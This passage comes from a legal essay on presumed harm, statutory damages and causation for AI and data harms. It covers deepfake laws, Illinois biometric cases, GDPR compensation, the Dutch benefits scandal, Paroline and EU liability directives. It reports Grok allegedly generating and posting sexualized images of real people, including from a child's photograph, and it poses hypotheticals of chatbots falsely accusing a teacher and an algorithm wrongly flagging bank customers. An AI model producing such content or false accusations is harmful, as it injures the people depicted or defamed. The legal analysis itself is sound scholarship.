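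The number of claimants has grown. A Wyoming woman alleges that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI used such images to train Grok (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). In late November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. Their central claim is that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

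A recent lawsuit shows the limits of any law that sets fixed damages for nude images. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and a hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that users asked Grok for sexual versions of it and that Grok posted them. Some showed her in a bikini or lingerie, one showed her without her hijab and original clothes, and others showed her with a slur written on her forehead. She says X hid the images from her when she reported them but left them visible to everyone else.

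If the images showed only that, they would probably fall outside section 6851 and the DEFIANCE Act, whose definitions require exposed genitals or nipples, or sexual conduct. British Columbia's term "nearly nude" would cover the lingerie, but not a picture that only removed the hijab. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that removing it was an attack on her religious identity. Like Clara, she also lost the choice of how much of herself to show. A legislature could extend a presumption of harm to such pictures, but a judge would then have to decide how much exposure counts for each claimant. It would be simpler to keep the fixed sum for nudity and sexual acts and let people like Al-Khatahtbeh prove their distress. She has considerable evidence, including reports to X and the police.

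### When the picture is labelled, or nobody has seen it

A law that protects people's control over sexual images of themselves should ignore labels, as the DEFIANCE Act does. Under that Act, an image counts as a forgery if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, whatever its caption or setting implies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the same test of realism but doesn't address labels, so Clara's colleague could argue under that law that the caption made the picture distinguishable. Both laws leave out crude drawings and obvious cartoons, which is sensible because a stick figure with Clara's name under it may be insulting but doesn't give anyone the experience of seeing her naked.

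Labels could still affect the size of the award. If everyone believes the label, it protects Clara's reputation, so she should not also recover for reputational damage. An advantage of the British Columbian model is that the tribunal sets the award and can take this into account, which a fixed sum does not allow.

Images that nobody has shared are a harder case. Suppose Clara's colleague made the picture and kept it on his laptop. She would have no claim under Section 6851, because it requires disclosure. The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue over production alone, but only if he knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented and that making the picture had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. So the bill does not presume harm here. In federal court she would also face *TransUnion*'s comparison with a letter left in a desk drawer. Sutton's remark that creating the images did harm came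 nine years before that decision, in a case where Boland had shown his images to other people.

The comparison is weaker for Clara than for the people whose terrorist alerts no business received. The man who made her picture has seen it, and she would not have chosen him to. An adult can also sue only after she finds out about the image, so nearly every claimant will have had the shock of discovering it. The main exceptions are children whose parents sue for them, as in *Boland*. It seems reasonable to presume some harm once Clara has found out, but not $150,000 of it, since only the man who made the picture saw it. An order to delete it would help her more.

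### Politicians and free speech

Sexual mockery of the powerful is an old form of satire, and a law that presumes harm from it could suppress political speech. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the damages a famous preacher had won for distress caused by a sexual parody that nobody could have taken as fact. The Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a parody without proving a false statement of fact and actual malice. A senator who sued over a deepfake labelled as fake would have to explain how her case differed from Falwell's.

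Laws against political deepfakes have also faced legal challenges. In 2024, California banned certain deceptive election material for up to 120 days before a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, sued on the day the governor signed the law. The dispute began with a parody video of Kamala Harris, and a federal judge struck the law down in August 2025, according to The Washington Stand's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Deepfake Law* (2025).

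Supporters of the sexual image laws answer that the laws cover only realistic nudity and sexual acts, so a video that makes a politician say absurd things is unaffected. They also point out that Section 6851 exempts matters of public concern, and that the DEFIANCE Act keeps that exemption for forgeries. The exemption may apply if a deepfake of a senator comments on something she did in office. If it only shows her naked, it is hard to say what it contributes to the debate. A cartoonist can call a senator corrupt without a photorealistic picture of her body. Sutton made a related point about Boland, who could have demonstrated the technology with pictures of adults or invented children.

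*Falwell* remains an obstacle to presuming harm to politicians, because a labelled fake lacks the falsehood that the Supreme Court required. A private person like Clara has a stronger case, because her body is not a matter of public concern and *Greenmoss* allows states to presume harm from false statements on purely private topics. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have also upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, most of them under the strictest First Amendment test. Those laws mainly concerned real images, so a court might treat fakes differently, but the interest in controlling intimate images of oneself is much the same.

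Other objections concern removal rather than damages. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the Act would cause trouble for every online service that hosts other people's content. Critics expect that services, with 48 hours to decide, will delete lawful pictures too, and the Act gives the person who posted a picture no way to challenge a mistaken removal. Brown, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, objected that the Act covers pictures of a celebrity's head on someone else's body. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress is on Sound Legal Footing* replied that the First Amendment has never protected every form of expression and that victims need quick removal.

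A claim for damages against the person who made a picture avoids the removal problem, because a court hears both sides before anyone pays. That may explain why Fight for the Future, which campaigns for free expression online, supports the DEFIANCE Act. Damages of $150,000 could still deter people from making lawful pictures, but the risk is small as long as the claimant must prove that the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented, because a careful artist can ask for consent first.

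### The user who asked and the company that built the tool

A presumption of harm does not settle whether Clara should sue her colleague or the app's developer, because the harm to her is the same whoever pays for it. That choice depends on fault. In July 2026, xAI tried to place the blame on users by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

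The case against a user is usually simpler. He chose the photograph, wrote the request and knew that the woman had not agreed. Under the DEFIANCE Act he would owe the fixed sum for asking for the image and receiving it. But he may be a teenager or have no money, and stopping him does not stop the next user. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* describes a lawsuit by a 17-year-old from New Jersey against the makers of ClothOff, an AI tool that a classmate had allegedly used on a photograph of her at the beach. San Francisco's city attorney has also sued 16 nudify websites.

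ClothOff is an easy target because its purpose is to undress people in photographs. Grok does many other things, and xAI can say that nobody there knew about a particular picture when Grok made it. The DEFIANCE Act requires the defendant to have produced the image knowingly, so a victim would probably need to show that the company had received complaints and carried on. Starbuck's letters to Google are meant to show the same thing in his defamation case. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, might also protect xAI, since it shields online services from many claims over content that other people provide. But it doesn't cover content that the service helped to create, and Grok made these pictures.

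The California Legislature (2025) considered a bill, AB 621, under which a company that provides services to a deepfake pornography site would be presumed to be helping it knowingly once a victim or prosecutor had notified the company. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) lists higher statutory damages for deepfake pornography among the changes in a group of new laws. In suits against companies, AB 621's presumption of fault may matter more than a presumption of harm, because few defendants will want to tell a jury that a fake nude did its victim no harm, but most will say they did not know about it.

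Minnesota avoided both questions by banning the tools. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026 and exposes companies to fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued a few days before it took effect. The US Justice Department sided with the company, but Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend the law, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported. His reasons, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), included that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images, and that he thought a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue.

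## Small harms to many people

A wrong fraud alert usually does much less harm to a person than a fake nude, but a single program can issue the same wrong alert about thousands of people. Suppose a bank's software wrongly marks 100,000 customers as likely fraudsters. For 95,000 of them, the worst result is a declined card and an annoying phone call. The other 5,000 lose €2,000 each, perhaps because the bank froze their accounts on the day the rent was due. Together they lose €10 million, but there may be no lawsuit, because suing over €2,000 can easily cost more than that.

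In the United States, the usual solution to this problem is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The members share the lawyers' fees, but they may still have to show that they were harmed. That is difficult for Dina, one of the bank's customers, because the bank refuses her a loan without mentioning the alert and she assumes that she earns too little. If the bank has also passed the alert to other lenders, one of them may use it against her three years later, or none of them may ever use it.

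In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) explain why such cases fit badly into ordinary lawsuits. Hundreds of unwanted emails from different companies are a real burden, though no single sender caused much of it. One organisation can also do a trivial amount of harm to each of several million people. The US Federal Trade Commission can act on the total, because its policy recognises that "a small harm to a large number of people" may be a substantial injury, but a judge in a private lawsuit normally looks at what happened to the person suing.

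Loss of control over personal data is especially hard to prove as harm. If a company improperly gives someone's data to another company, the effect depends on what the second company does with it, which may happen after the time limit for suing has passed. Some courts have instead accepted unusual kinds of harm. In 2012, a federal judge in California accepted that iPhone owners had alleged harm from apps collecting their data without permission, because the transmissions drained their batteries and used up storage space. Citron and Solove call this a legal fiction, since the owners' real complaint was the data collection.

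### Whether harm should matter at all

Citron and Solove argue that whether a plaintiff must prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. A plaintiff who wants compensation should have to show harm. If the purpose is to discourage companies from breaking the law, the court should ask only what sum would discourage them. If the plaintiff wants the company to stop, the court should order it to stop without requiring proof of harm. In their view, judges who add that requirement to statutes that don't contain it are overriding the legislature.

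Citron and Solove's case for letting private people enforce the law depends on how little regulators can do. A US law restricts automated and unsolicited marketing calls. In one year, the agency responsible received 47,704 complaints and issued 23 citations. Congress also let people sue over such calls for $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Melody Stoops bought 35 mobile phones so that she could receive these calls and sue. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed her case because calls she had hoped to receive did not invade her privacy. Citron and Solove think she was doing what Congress wanted.

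They are right that the callers behaved just as badly whether or not Stoops wanted the calls. But her case also shows what business groups object to. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2022), part of the country's largest business lobby, complains of "no-injury class actions", in which everyone in a large group claims a fixed sum even if the violation did them no harm. Ten Eyck (2025) finds the same incentive to combine claims in California, where lawyers have used a state privacy law against websites that record conversations in their chat boxes. The law sets a fairly high fixed sum for each violation, and a popular website commits many.

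The money from these lawsuits doesn't always reach the people they are brought for. According to Biometric Update, a report by the same business group found that only 4% to 8% of eligible consumers file a claim when a company settles, although the figure was 30% in lawsuits over unwanted calls. The law professor Joanna Shepherd surveyed the results of these class actions and found that class members typically received less than 9% of the money. *Results in so-called no-injury class actions*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that the term "no-injury" is a fiction, because wrongdoing can hurt people and be worth deterring even if many of them would struggle to put a figure on the harm.

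Citron and Solove concede much of the companies' argument. They say that many class actions amount to a "shake down", in which companies pay the lawyers to go away. They also worry that giving a few cents each to a billion people would barely help them but could bankrupt the company or frighten others into giving up useful services.

So a legislature that wants to deter a wrong has to work out the total a company should pay before dividing it among the people affected. The standard economic method is to divide the harm by the chance that the company will have to pay. If the bank in the example is certain to be caught, €10 million is enough. If banks are caught for only one such failure in four, the bank should pay €40 million, to make up for the three times it would escape paying. A sum per person chosen without this calculation may be far too high or too low.

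### A fixed sum in Illinois

Illinois set damages per violation in its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, eye or hand. Under the Act's remedies section (*740 ILCS 14/20*), a victim may recover $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, or actual damages if those are higher. Facebook, which had used face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs, settled a class action under the Act for $650 million, and well over a million people claimed a share.

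*Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) is the leading case on harm under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Six Flags scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumb for a season pass, and his mother sued because it had not obtained written consent. She did not allege that anyone had misused the print, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that she didn't have to, because violating the Act was injury enough. Six Flags could not have won by showing that the boy was unharmed, so the violation is actionable without damage and does not merely create a rebuttable presumption of harm.

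Like Citron and Solove, the court mainly reasoned that a company has a strong incentive to prevent harm if it has to pay before anything goes wrong. The legislature's further reason for treating fingerprints differently from other data was that people can replace a leaked Social Security number but not a fingerprint. This is a fair argument for acting before the harm occurs, though it doesn't show how much money the lost control is worth.

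Four years later, in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide how to count violations. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, where employees had to scan their fingerprints to open their pay stubs or use a computer. An outside company checked each scan. White Castle did not ask for Cothron's consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. It argued that her claim had arisen with the first scan in 2008, so she had sued too late. She replied that each scan was a new violation, so the later ones fell within the time limit.

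The judges agreed with her by four to three. The majority read the Act as forbidding a company to "collect" or "capture" a fingerprint without consent, and the system had to capture it again each time to compare it with the stored copy. The dissenters thought that Cothron had lost control of her fingerprint only once, because scanning it again gave White Castle nothing it didn't already have, just as a person who repeats her middle name to a friend reveals it only the first time.

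The dissent gives the more convincing account of harm. An employee who scans her finger 1,000 times is not 1,000 times worse off than one who scans it once. The majority answered that harm is beside the point because the violation itself is the injury. It also quoted a federal court's worry that a company that had already broken the law would have little reason to start obeying it if later violations cost nothing.

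But if every scan counted as a violation, White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former employees could claim more than $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or roughly 360 violations each at the higher rate of $5,000. The majority replied that courts must apply clear wording even when the result is harsh. It noted, however, that under the Act a winner "may" recover these sums, so a judge can award less, and that nothing in the Act suggested the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. It also invited the legislature to reconsider.

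Awards could be very large even without counting every scan. According to the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, the first jury to hear a case under the Act awarded $228 million against the railway company BNSF in 2022, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers whose fingerprints had been scanned at its yards. After *Cothron* made clear that the sums were discretionary, the trial judge ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

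In August 2024, the legislature changed how violations are counted. If a company repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method, that is now one violation, with "at most, one recovery". The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. Under this rule, White Castle's 9,500 employees could claim no more than $47.5 million for reckless collection, and another $47.5 million if a court treated disclosure to the outside company as a separate violation. Even the combined $95 million is less than 1 percent of $17 billion.

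The amendment did not say whether it covered lawsuits already filed. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the judges reasoned that the legislature had changed the remedy but not the companies' duties. They also read the $1,000 and $5,000 amounts as maximums that a judge may reduce. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) reported that the difference to companies could be millions or even billions of dollars.

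Illinois law still lets people collect money without evidence of harm, but the sum is less fixed than it looks. Judges can therefore prevent absurd totals, though neither side knows in advance what a violation will cost, which removes much of the appeal of a fixed sum.

### Damage that Europeans still have to prove

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people can claim compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress, as well as for lost money. The GDPR does not set a sum or presume that the damage occurred. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled both points in a case about an algorithm.

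From 2017, Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, collected information on the population's political leanings. An algorithm used social and demographic data to sort addresses into target groups. It inferred that one man, who had not consented, had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company did not share this inference with anyone, but he was upset and felt exposed, and he asked for €1,000. The CJEU ruled that he had to prove that the violation had caused him damage, but that the damage did not have to be serious, according to its press release *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023).

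The result is almost the reverse of Illinois law. A mother in Illinois can claim over her son's thumbprint without showing any effect on him, while the Austrian had to show that the political label affected him, if only slightly. The rule in the Austrian's case is more generous than English defamation law, which requires serious harm.

How much this requirement matters depends on what counts as damage. In April 2021, the data of more than 500 million Facebook users appeared on the internet after unknown people used the site's search function for telephone numbers to match numbers with profiles, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Many victims could not show that anyone had used their data against them. On 18 November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of the data was itself non-material damage, so victims do not have to prove misuse or even fear of it.

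The court suggested that around €100 would be reasonable for loss of control alone. According to the news site heise online, the court sent the case back to a court in Cologne to examine whether the claimant had validly consented, and the amount was likely to disappoint users who had asked for €1,000 or more. Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, notes that claimants could also ask for a declaration that the company must pay for future damage. That suits a leak because a fraudster may use the telephone number years later, and the victim could then recover more than the initial sum if she proved the further damage.

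The German court defined harm so that proving the leak usually proves the damage. For most victims, this has the same result as a presumption of harm, though the court did not adopt one. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that if all six million affected German users claimed their €100, the total would be €600 million before legal costs. That is unlikely, since few people go to court for €100 and German law doesn't automatically include everyone affected in a class action, whereas American law often does.

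The remaining need for proof can defeat a claim. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), the claimant said that a record from the same leak had appeared on the dark web, but it contained only a mobile number and a gender. The appeals court didn't decide whether Facebook had broken the law, because in its view the claimant had suffered no damage either way. If the law had set a fixed sum for each violation, the outcome would have depended on that question. The court's view seems sensible for a number without a name, but it means that somebody has to check each person's leaked record before that person gets €100.

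In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *Quirin Privatbank*, a case about a bank that had mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone else. The court confirmed that worry or annoyance can be enough for compensation if the applicant proves that he felt it and that the violation caused it. Someone who never noticed the mistake could not prove this.

If the bank leaked the alert or passed it to other lenders, Dina could argue in Germany that she had lost control of information about herself. If the bank kept the alert in its own system, she would probably need to show distress or a refused loan. She has no reason to claim for distress or a refused loan until she learns about the alert.

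### The Dutch payment of €30,000

The Netherlands gave far more to far fewer people. Dutch parents can receive childcare benefits in advance and may have to repay any they were not entitled to. For years the tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small paperwork mistakes, and demanded the whole amount back. Some owed tens of thousands of euros, and families lost homes and jobs. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which applications its staff should check, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

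In December 2020, after a parliamentary inquiry condemned what happened, the government promised each wronged parent a flat €30,000. A parent had to show that the authority had wronged her but did not have to prove her losses. If she thought she had lost more, she could ask for a full assessment and then take further losses to a separate committee. If the assessment came out below €30,000, she still kept the full €30,000.

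The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, so the flat payments alone come to more than €1.2 billion. Some of that went to people who had lost much less than €30,000, but families in deep debt could get help quickly, while the full assessments took years. The flat sum was easier to defend than a presumption in a new kind of case, because the government already knew that many of these parents had suffered badly. In the rough test for presuming harm, h was high, and most victims had lost, or never had, the papers to prove their losses.

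The €30,000 was for the damage done when the authority demanded benefits back and refused to listen to the parents, not for a wrong risk score. The score only led an official to look at an application. Someone with a high score whose benefits continued as normal had no claim to the payment.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of them listed without good reason. In 2022 the Dutch data protection regulator fined it €3.7 million for the list, or less than €14 per person. The fine went to the state, not to the people listed. It penalized a widespread violation whose effects on most individuals nobody had measured, while the €30,000 compensated a smaller group for ruinous treatment.

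### Paying for 100,000 wrong alerts

Like the Dutch blacklist, the bank's alerts did little harm to most people and a lot to a few. The following table compares three rules, assuming that one in five of the 5,000 customers who each lost €2,000 can prove it, that everyone entitled to money claims it, and that a declined card and a telephone call are not worth compensating. Under the third rule, everyone gets €100, and anyone who proves a loss gets €2,000 in total.

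| Rule | The bank pays | Who gets too little | Who gets too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer must prove her loss | €2 million | 4,000 people, by €2,000 each | Nobody |
| €100 for everyone | €10 million | 5,000 people, by €1,900 each | 95,000 people, by €100 each |
| €100 for everyone, and more with proof | €11.9 million | 4,000 people, by €1,900 each | 95,000 people, by €100 each |

If each customer must prove her loss, no money goes to the wrong people, but the bank pays at most €2 million, a fifth of the harm it did. It would pay less in practice, because some of the 1,000 customers with evidence would not sue over €2,000. If fixing the software costs €3 million, the bank saves money by leaving it alone.

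The €100 sum makes the bank pay exactly what its customers lost in total, which is the right amount for deterrence if the bank is certain to be caught. But it compensates victims poorly, because only €500,000 of the €10 million goes to people who lost money, and each of them recovers a twentieth of their loss. Raising the sum would not help much, because every extra euro for a real victim costs the bank another €19 for people who lost nothing.

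Letting customers claim more than the flat sum if they can prove a larger loss helps the 1,000 who have evidence, at an extra cost of €1.9 million. The other 4,000 with large losses remain almost as badly off as before, and the bank now pays more than the harm it did. The Dutch scheme and the German ruling, with its declaration about future damage, have roughly this structure. It works best if most people with a large loss can prove it. If four in five of the 5,000 could do so, only 1,000 would be left with €100, and the bank would pay €17.6 million.

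The other 95,000 customers are overpaid unless a wrong alert is harm in itself. If a court valued lost control over such information at €100, as the German court did for the Facebook leak, they would be owed the flat sum. The total harm would then be at least €19.5 million, and of the three rules, the flat sum with proof would come closest to it. If the alert never left the bank and most customers never noticed it, €100 seems too high.

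The size of the flat sum matters more than anything else in the table. At the Dutch rate of €30,000, the bank would owe €3 billion for €10 million of losses. At €1,000, about the lower figure in Illinois, it would owe €100 million. If a statute applied that €1,000 each time the software consulted the alert, and it did so 50 times per customer, the bank would owe €5 billion, though no customer would be worse off than if the software had consulted it once.

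The sums also depend on everyone claiming. If only 8% did, the highest rate in the business group's report for settlements other than those over unwanted calls, the €100 rule would cost the bank €800,000, and most of that would go to people who had lost nothing. Unlike a chatbot company that doesn't know who believed an accusation against Ana, the bank has a list of the customers it flagged and can pay the money into their accounts without waiting for claims. Its records also show whose accounts it froze and for how long, so it could tell those 5,000 people that they may be owed more.

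## Harm whose cause cannot be traced

Ana has no equivalent of the bank's records. Suppose again that the school dismisses her without giving a reason, but this time three chatbots from different companies are calling her an embezzler when it happens. Even if she could show that someone at the school had asked a chatbot about her, she might not know which chatbot they had used.

Presuming harm would not help the dismissed employee, because her lost salary is not in dispute. She lacks proof that a developer's mistake led to her dismissal. She would have to show that the mistake produced the false answer, that someone at the school read it, and that this person acted on it. A court that presumed causation would assume one or more of these steps. Where the law makes companies pay for defective products, a court could also presume that the product was defective.

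### Thousands of people with the same pictures

An American woman known in court as Amy was eight and nine when her uncle sexually abused her to make pictures of it. He went to prison, and a court ordered him to pay her about $6,000. By 1999 her therapist thought she had recovered. At 17 she learned that people were trading the pictures online, and that thousands had them. She began to fear that anyone she met might recognise her. She estimated her losses from the trade at almost $3.4 million, mostly income she would be unable to earn.

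Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty in 2009 to possessing child sexual abuse images, two of which showed a victim known as Amy. Federal law required him to pay "the full amount of the victim's losses", but Amy did not know who he was, and both sides agreed that none of her losses came from knowing about him in particular. If he had never looked at the pictures, thousands of other people still would have. The trial judge awarded her nothing because the prosecutors could not show what part of her losses he had caused. An appeals court held him liable for all of them.

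The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) rejected both results, five to four. Justice Kennedy thought it would be absurd to turn a victim away because too many people had wronged her. He cited a standard example from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Three people lean on a parked car at the same moment and it rolls off a cliff. None pushed hard enough to move it alone, and any two could have moved it without the third, yet the law treats each as a cause. But Kennedy would not make one man pay for what thousands of strangers had done, especially since that man probably had no legal way to recover the others' shares.

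In Paroline v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a person convicted of possessing child sexual abuse images should pay the victim an amount that reflects his "relative role in the causal process" behind her losses. The judge starts with the victim's total loss from the trade in the images, then considers how many other offenders courts have convicted or are likely to convict, roughly how many more there are, how many of the victim's images the defendant had, and whether he distributed them or helped make them. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, wanted an award that was neither severe nor a token.

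Justice Kennedy admitted that setting each defendant's share involves estimation. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought it was almost entirely estimation. Some courts had awarded Amy her full losses, while others had ordered defendants in very similar cases to pay anywhere from $50 to $530,000. Amy's lawyers had estimated Paroline's share at one part in 71,000, or $47. That figure fits the majority's relative-role approach quite closely, but it is the kind of trivial award the majority said it did not want. Roberts would have awarded nothing under the existing statute and left Congress to fix it. Justice Sotomayor, in a separate dissent, would have ordered Paroline to pay the whole sum, in instalments if necessary.

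Congress fixed this problem for victims of child pornography in the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*. The judge first determines the victim's total losses from the trade in her pictures, then orders each person convicted of trafficking in them, which includes possessing them, to pay a share that reflects his role but is never less than $3,000. Payments stop once the victim has recovered her total. Amy, one of the victims the Act is named after, would need more than 1,100 convicted defendants paying the minimum to recover $3.4 million. A victim can instead take a single payment, originally $35,000 and now linked to inflation, from a fund that convicted offenders help to finance. To get it, she has to show only that she is a victim of the defendant's crime.

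The lawyer who argued Amy's case wrote in *The Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act Is Signed Into Law*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the Act would help victims recover in full. *The Amy, Vicky and Andy Fine* (2018), on the legal blog Simple Justice, objected that Congress had created a $3,000 fine and called it restitution. That is a fair description of any single defendant's payment, since $3,000 is more than sixty times $47. Unlike a fine, though, these payments end once the victim has recovered her losses. The Act sets a minimum for the defendant's share without presuming the size of the harm.

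### A picture passed around, an accusation repeated

Suppose the fake nude of Clara, the pharmacist, spreads beyond the office. Two thousand people forward it, and she loses $40,000 in wages and medical bills. The colleague who made it is the obvious defendant, because the picture would not exist without him. Kennedy noted that the ordinary test of causation is usually easy to meet for the person who produces or first distributes an image.

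The people who forwarded it are more like Paroline. An equal share for each would be $20, which is too little to sue for. In Amy's case the government had already prosecuted Paroline, so she needed only a restitution order. A civil claimant has to pay for her own lawsuit, which makes a minimum share even more important. At $3,000 each, Clara would recover her whole loss from 14 people, and the other 1,986 would pay nothing. That is unequal, but less so than making the first person she finds pay all $40,000.

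Everyone who had Amy's pictures added a little to the same fear, but Ana's loss may have come from only one of the three chatbots. If the head of her school asked one chatbot and dismissed her because of its answer, that chatbot's company caused the entire loss.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the claimant's direction and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell whose it was, so California's highest court held both hunters liable unless one of them could prove that the shot was not his. The ruling is fair because both had been careless and one of them had certainly hit him. Ana can't show that carelessness caused her dismissal, because the school may have dismissed her to save money.

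She would first need evidence that someone there had consulted a chatbot, such as an email quoting one. A court could then reasonably ask the three companies to show from their logs that their chatbots did not give the answer. If the logs no longer exist, it could divide her lost salary among the companies according to how many people in the area use each chatbot. This is the same method as the $47 calculation, but with three defendants instead of 71,000, each share would be large enough to be worth collecting.

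### Defective software in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), contains the most detailed presumptions about causes and defects. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but an AI system substantially changed by an update may count as a new product from the date of the update.

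Even careful manufacturers are liable under the directive if their product did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

Suppose an insulin pump gives Erik, a diabetic, an overdose that puts him in hospital for a week. The pump's glucose sensor, the AI program that sets the dose and the pump itself come from three companies. Erik must prove a defect, his injury and the link between them, but he need not find out which part failed. The pump's manufacturer is liable for defects in the parts it built in. The maker of the faulty part is also liable, and Erik can recover the full amount from either.

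Once Erik has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the defendant must also disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, this can include documents the company has to compile for the purpose. A court can require the company to present the evidence in a form that Erik can understand.

If the evidence still leaves a gap, the court may have to presume part of his case.

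| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | The causal link |
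| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove the link. Courts in many EU countries normally demand a high degree of probability, but here Erik would need to show only that the pump's defect was a likely cause. He has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he does not have to prove that difficulty.

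The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The pump's log might show that Erik had ordered an extra dose by hand, or hospital tests might point to a different illness. If EU or national law required the pump to keep a log and it has none, the court presumes the defect. The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update under its control.

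The directive never presumes the damage itself. It covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that the owner does not use only for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation, and under its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. So the directive gives Ana no claim for her lost standing or lost salary, and Dina no claim for her refused loan.

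If the accusation made Ana clinically depressed, her illness would count as damage. But the developer would argue that a false sentence is information, and that information is not a product under the preamble. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot that gives equally bad advice is harder to classify, because the program is a product but its answer looks like information. Someone hospitalized after following a chatbot's instructions about a medicine could lose the case solely because the answer is treated as information.

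### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to cover the harms that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and attacks on dignity, and to businesses as well as individuals. But the claimant would have had to show that somebody was at fault.

It can be almost impossible to prove that a developer's fault, such as training a model on poor data, caused the model to give a false answer. Under Article 4 of the proposal, a court would have presumed this link if the claimant proved both the fault and that the output had caused her damage, and if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the court would also have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult. The developer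 could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

Under this proposal, if Ana proved that a developer had carelessly ignored her complaints, the court would presume that this carelessness led to the next false answer. She would still have to prove that the answer led to her dismissal, which is the link she needs help with. The proposal would have been far more useful to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, if he had been performing in Europe, because the organisers told him why they had cancelled his concert.

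In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone points out another gap in the proposal. Its preamble excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or a recommendation, although people often follow such recommendations without checking them. She thinks courts might have closed this gap, because the EU's highest court had already looked past the formal human decision in a case about credit scores. She also notes, in reply to critics who feared over-regulation, that the proposal changed only the rules of evidence, not national definitions of fault.

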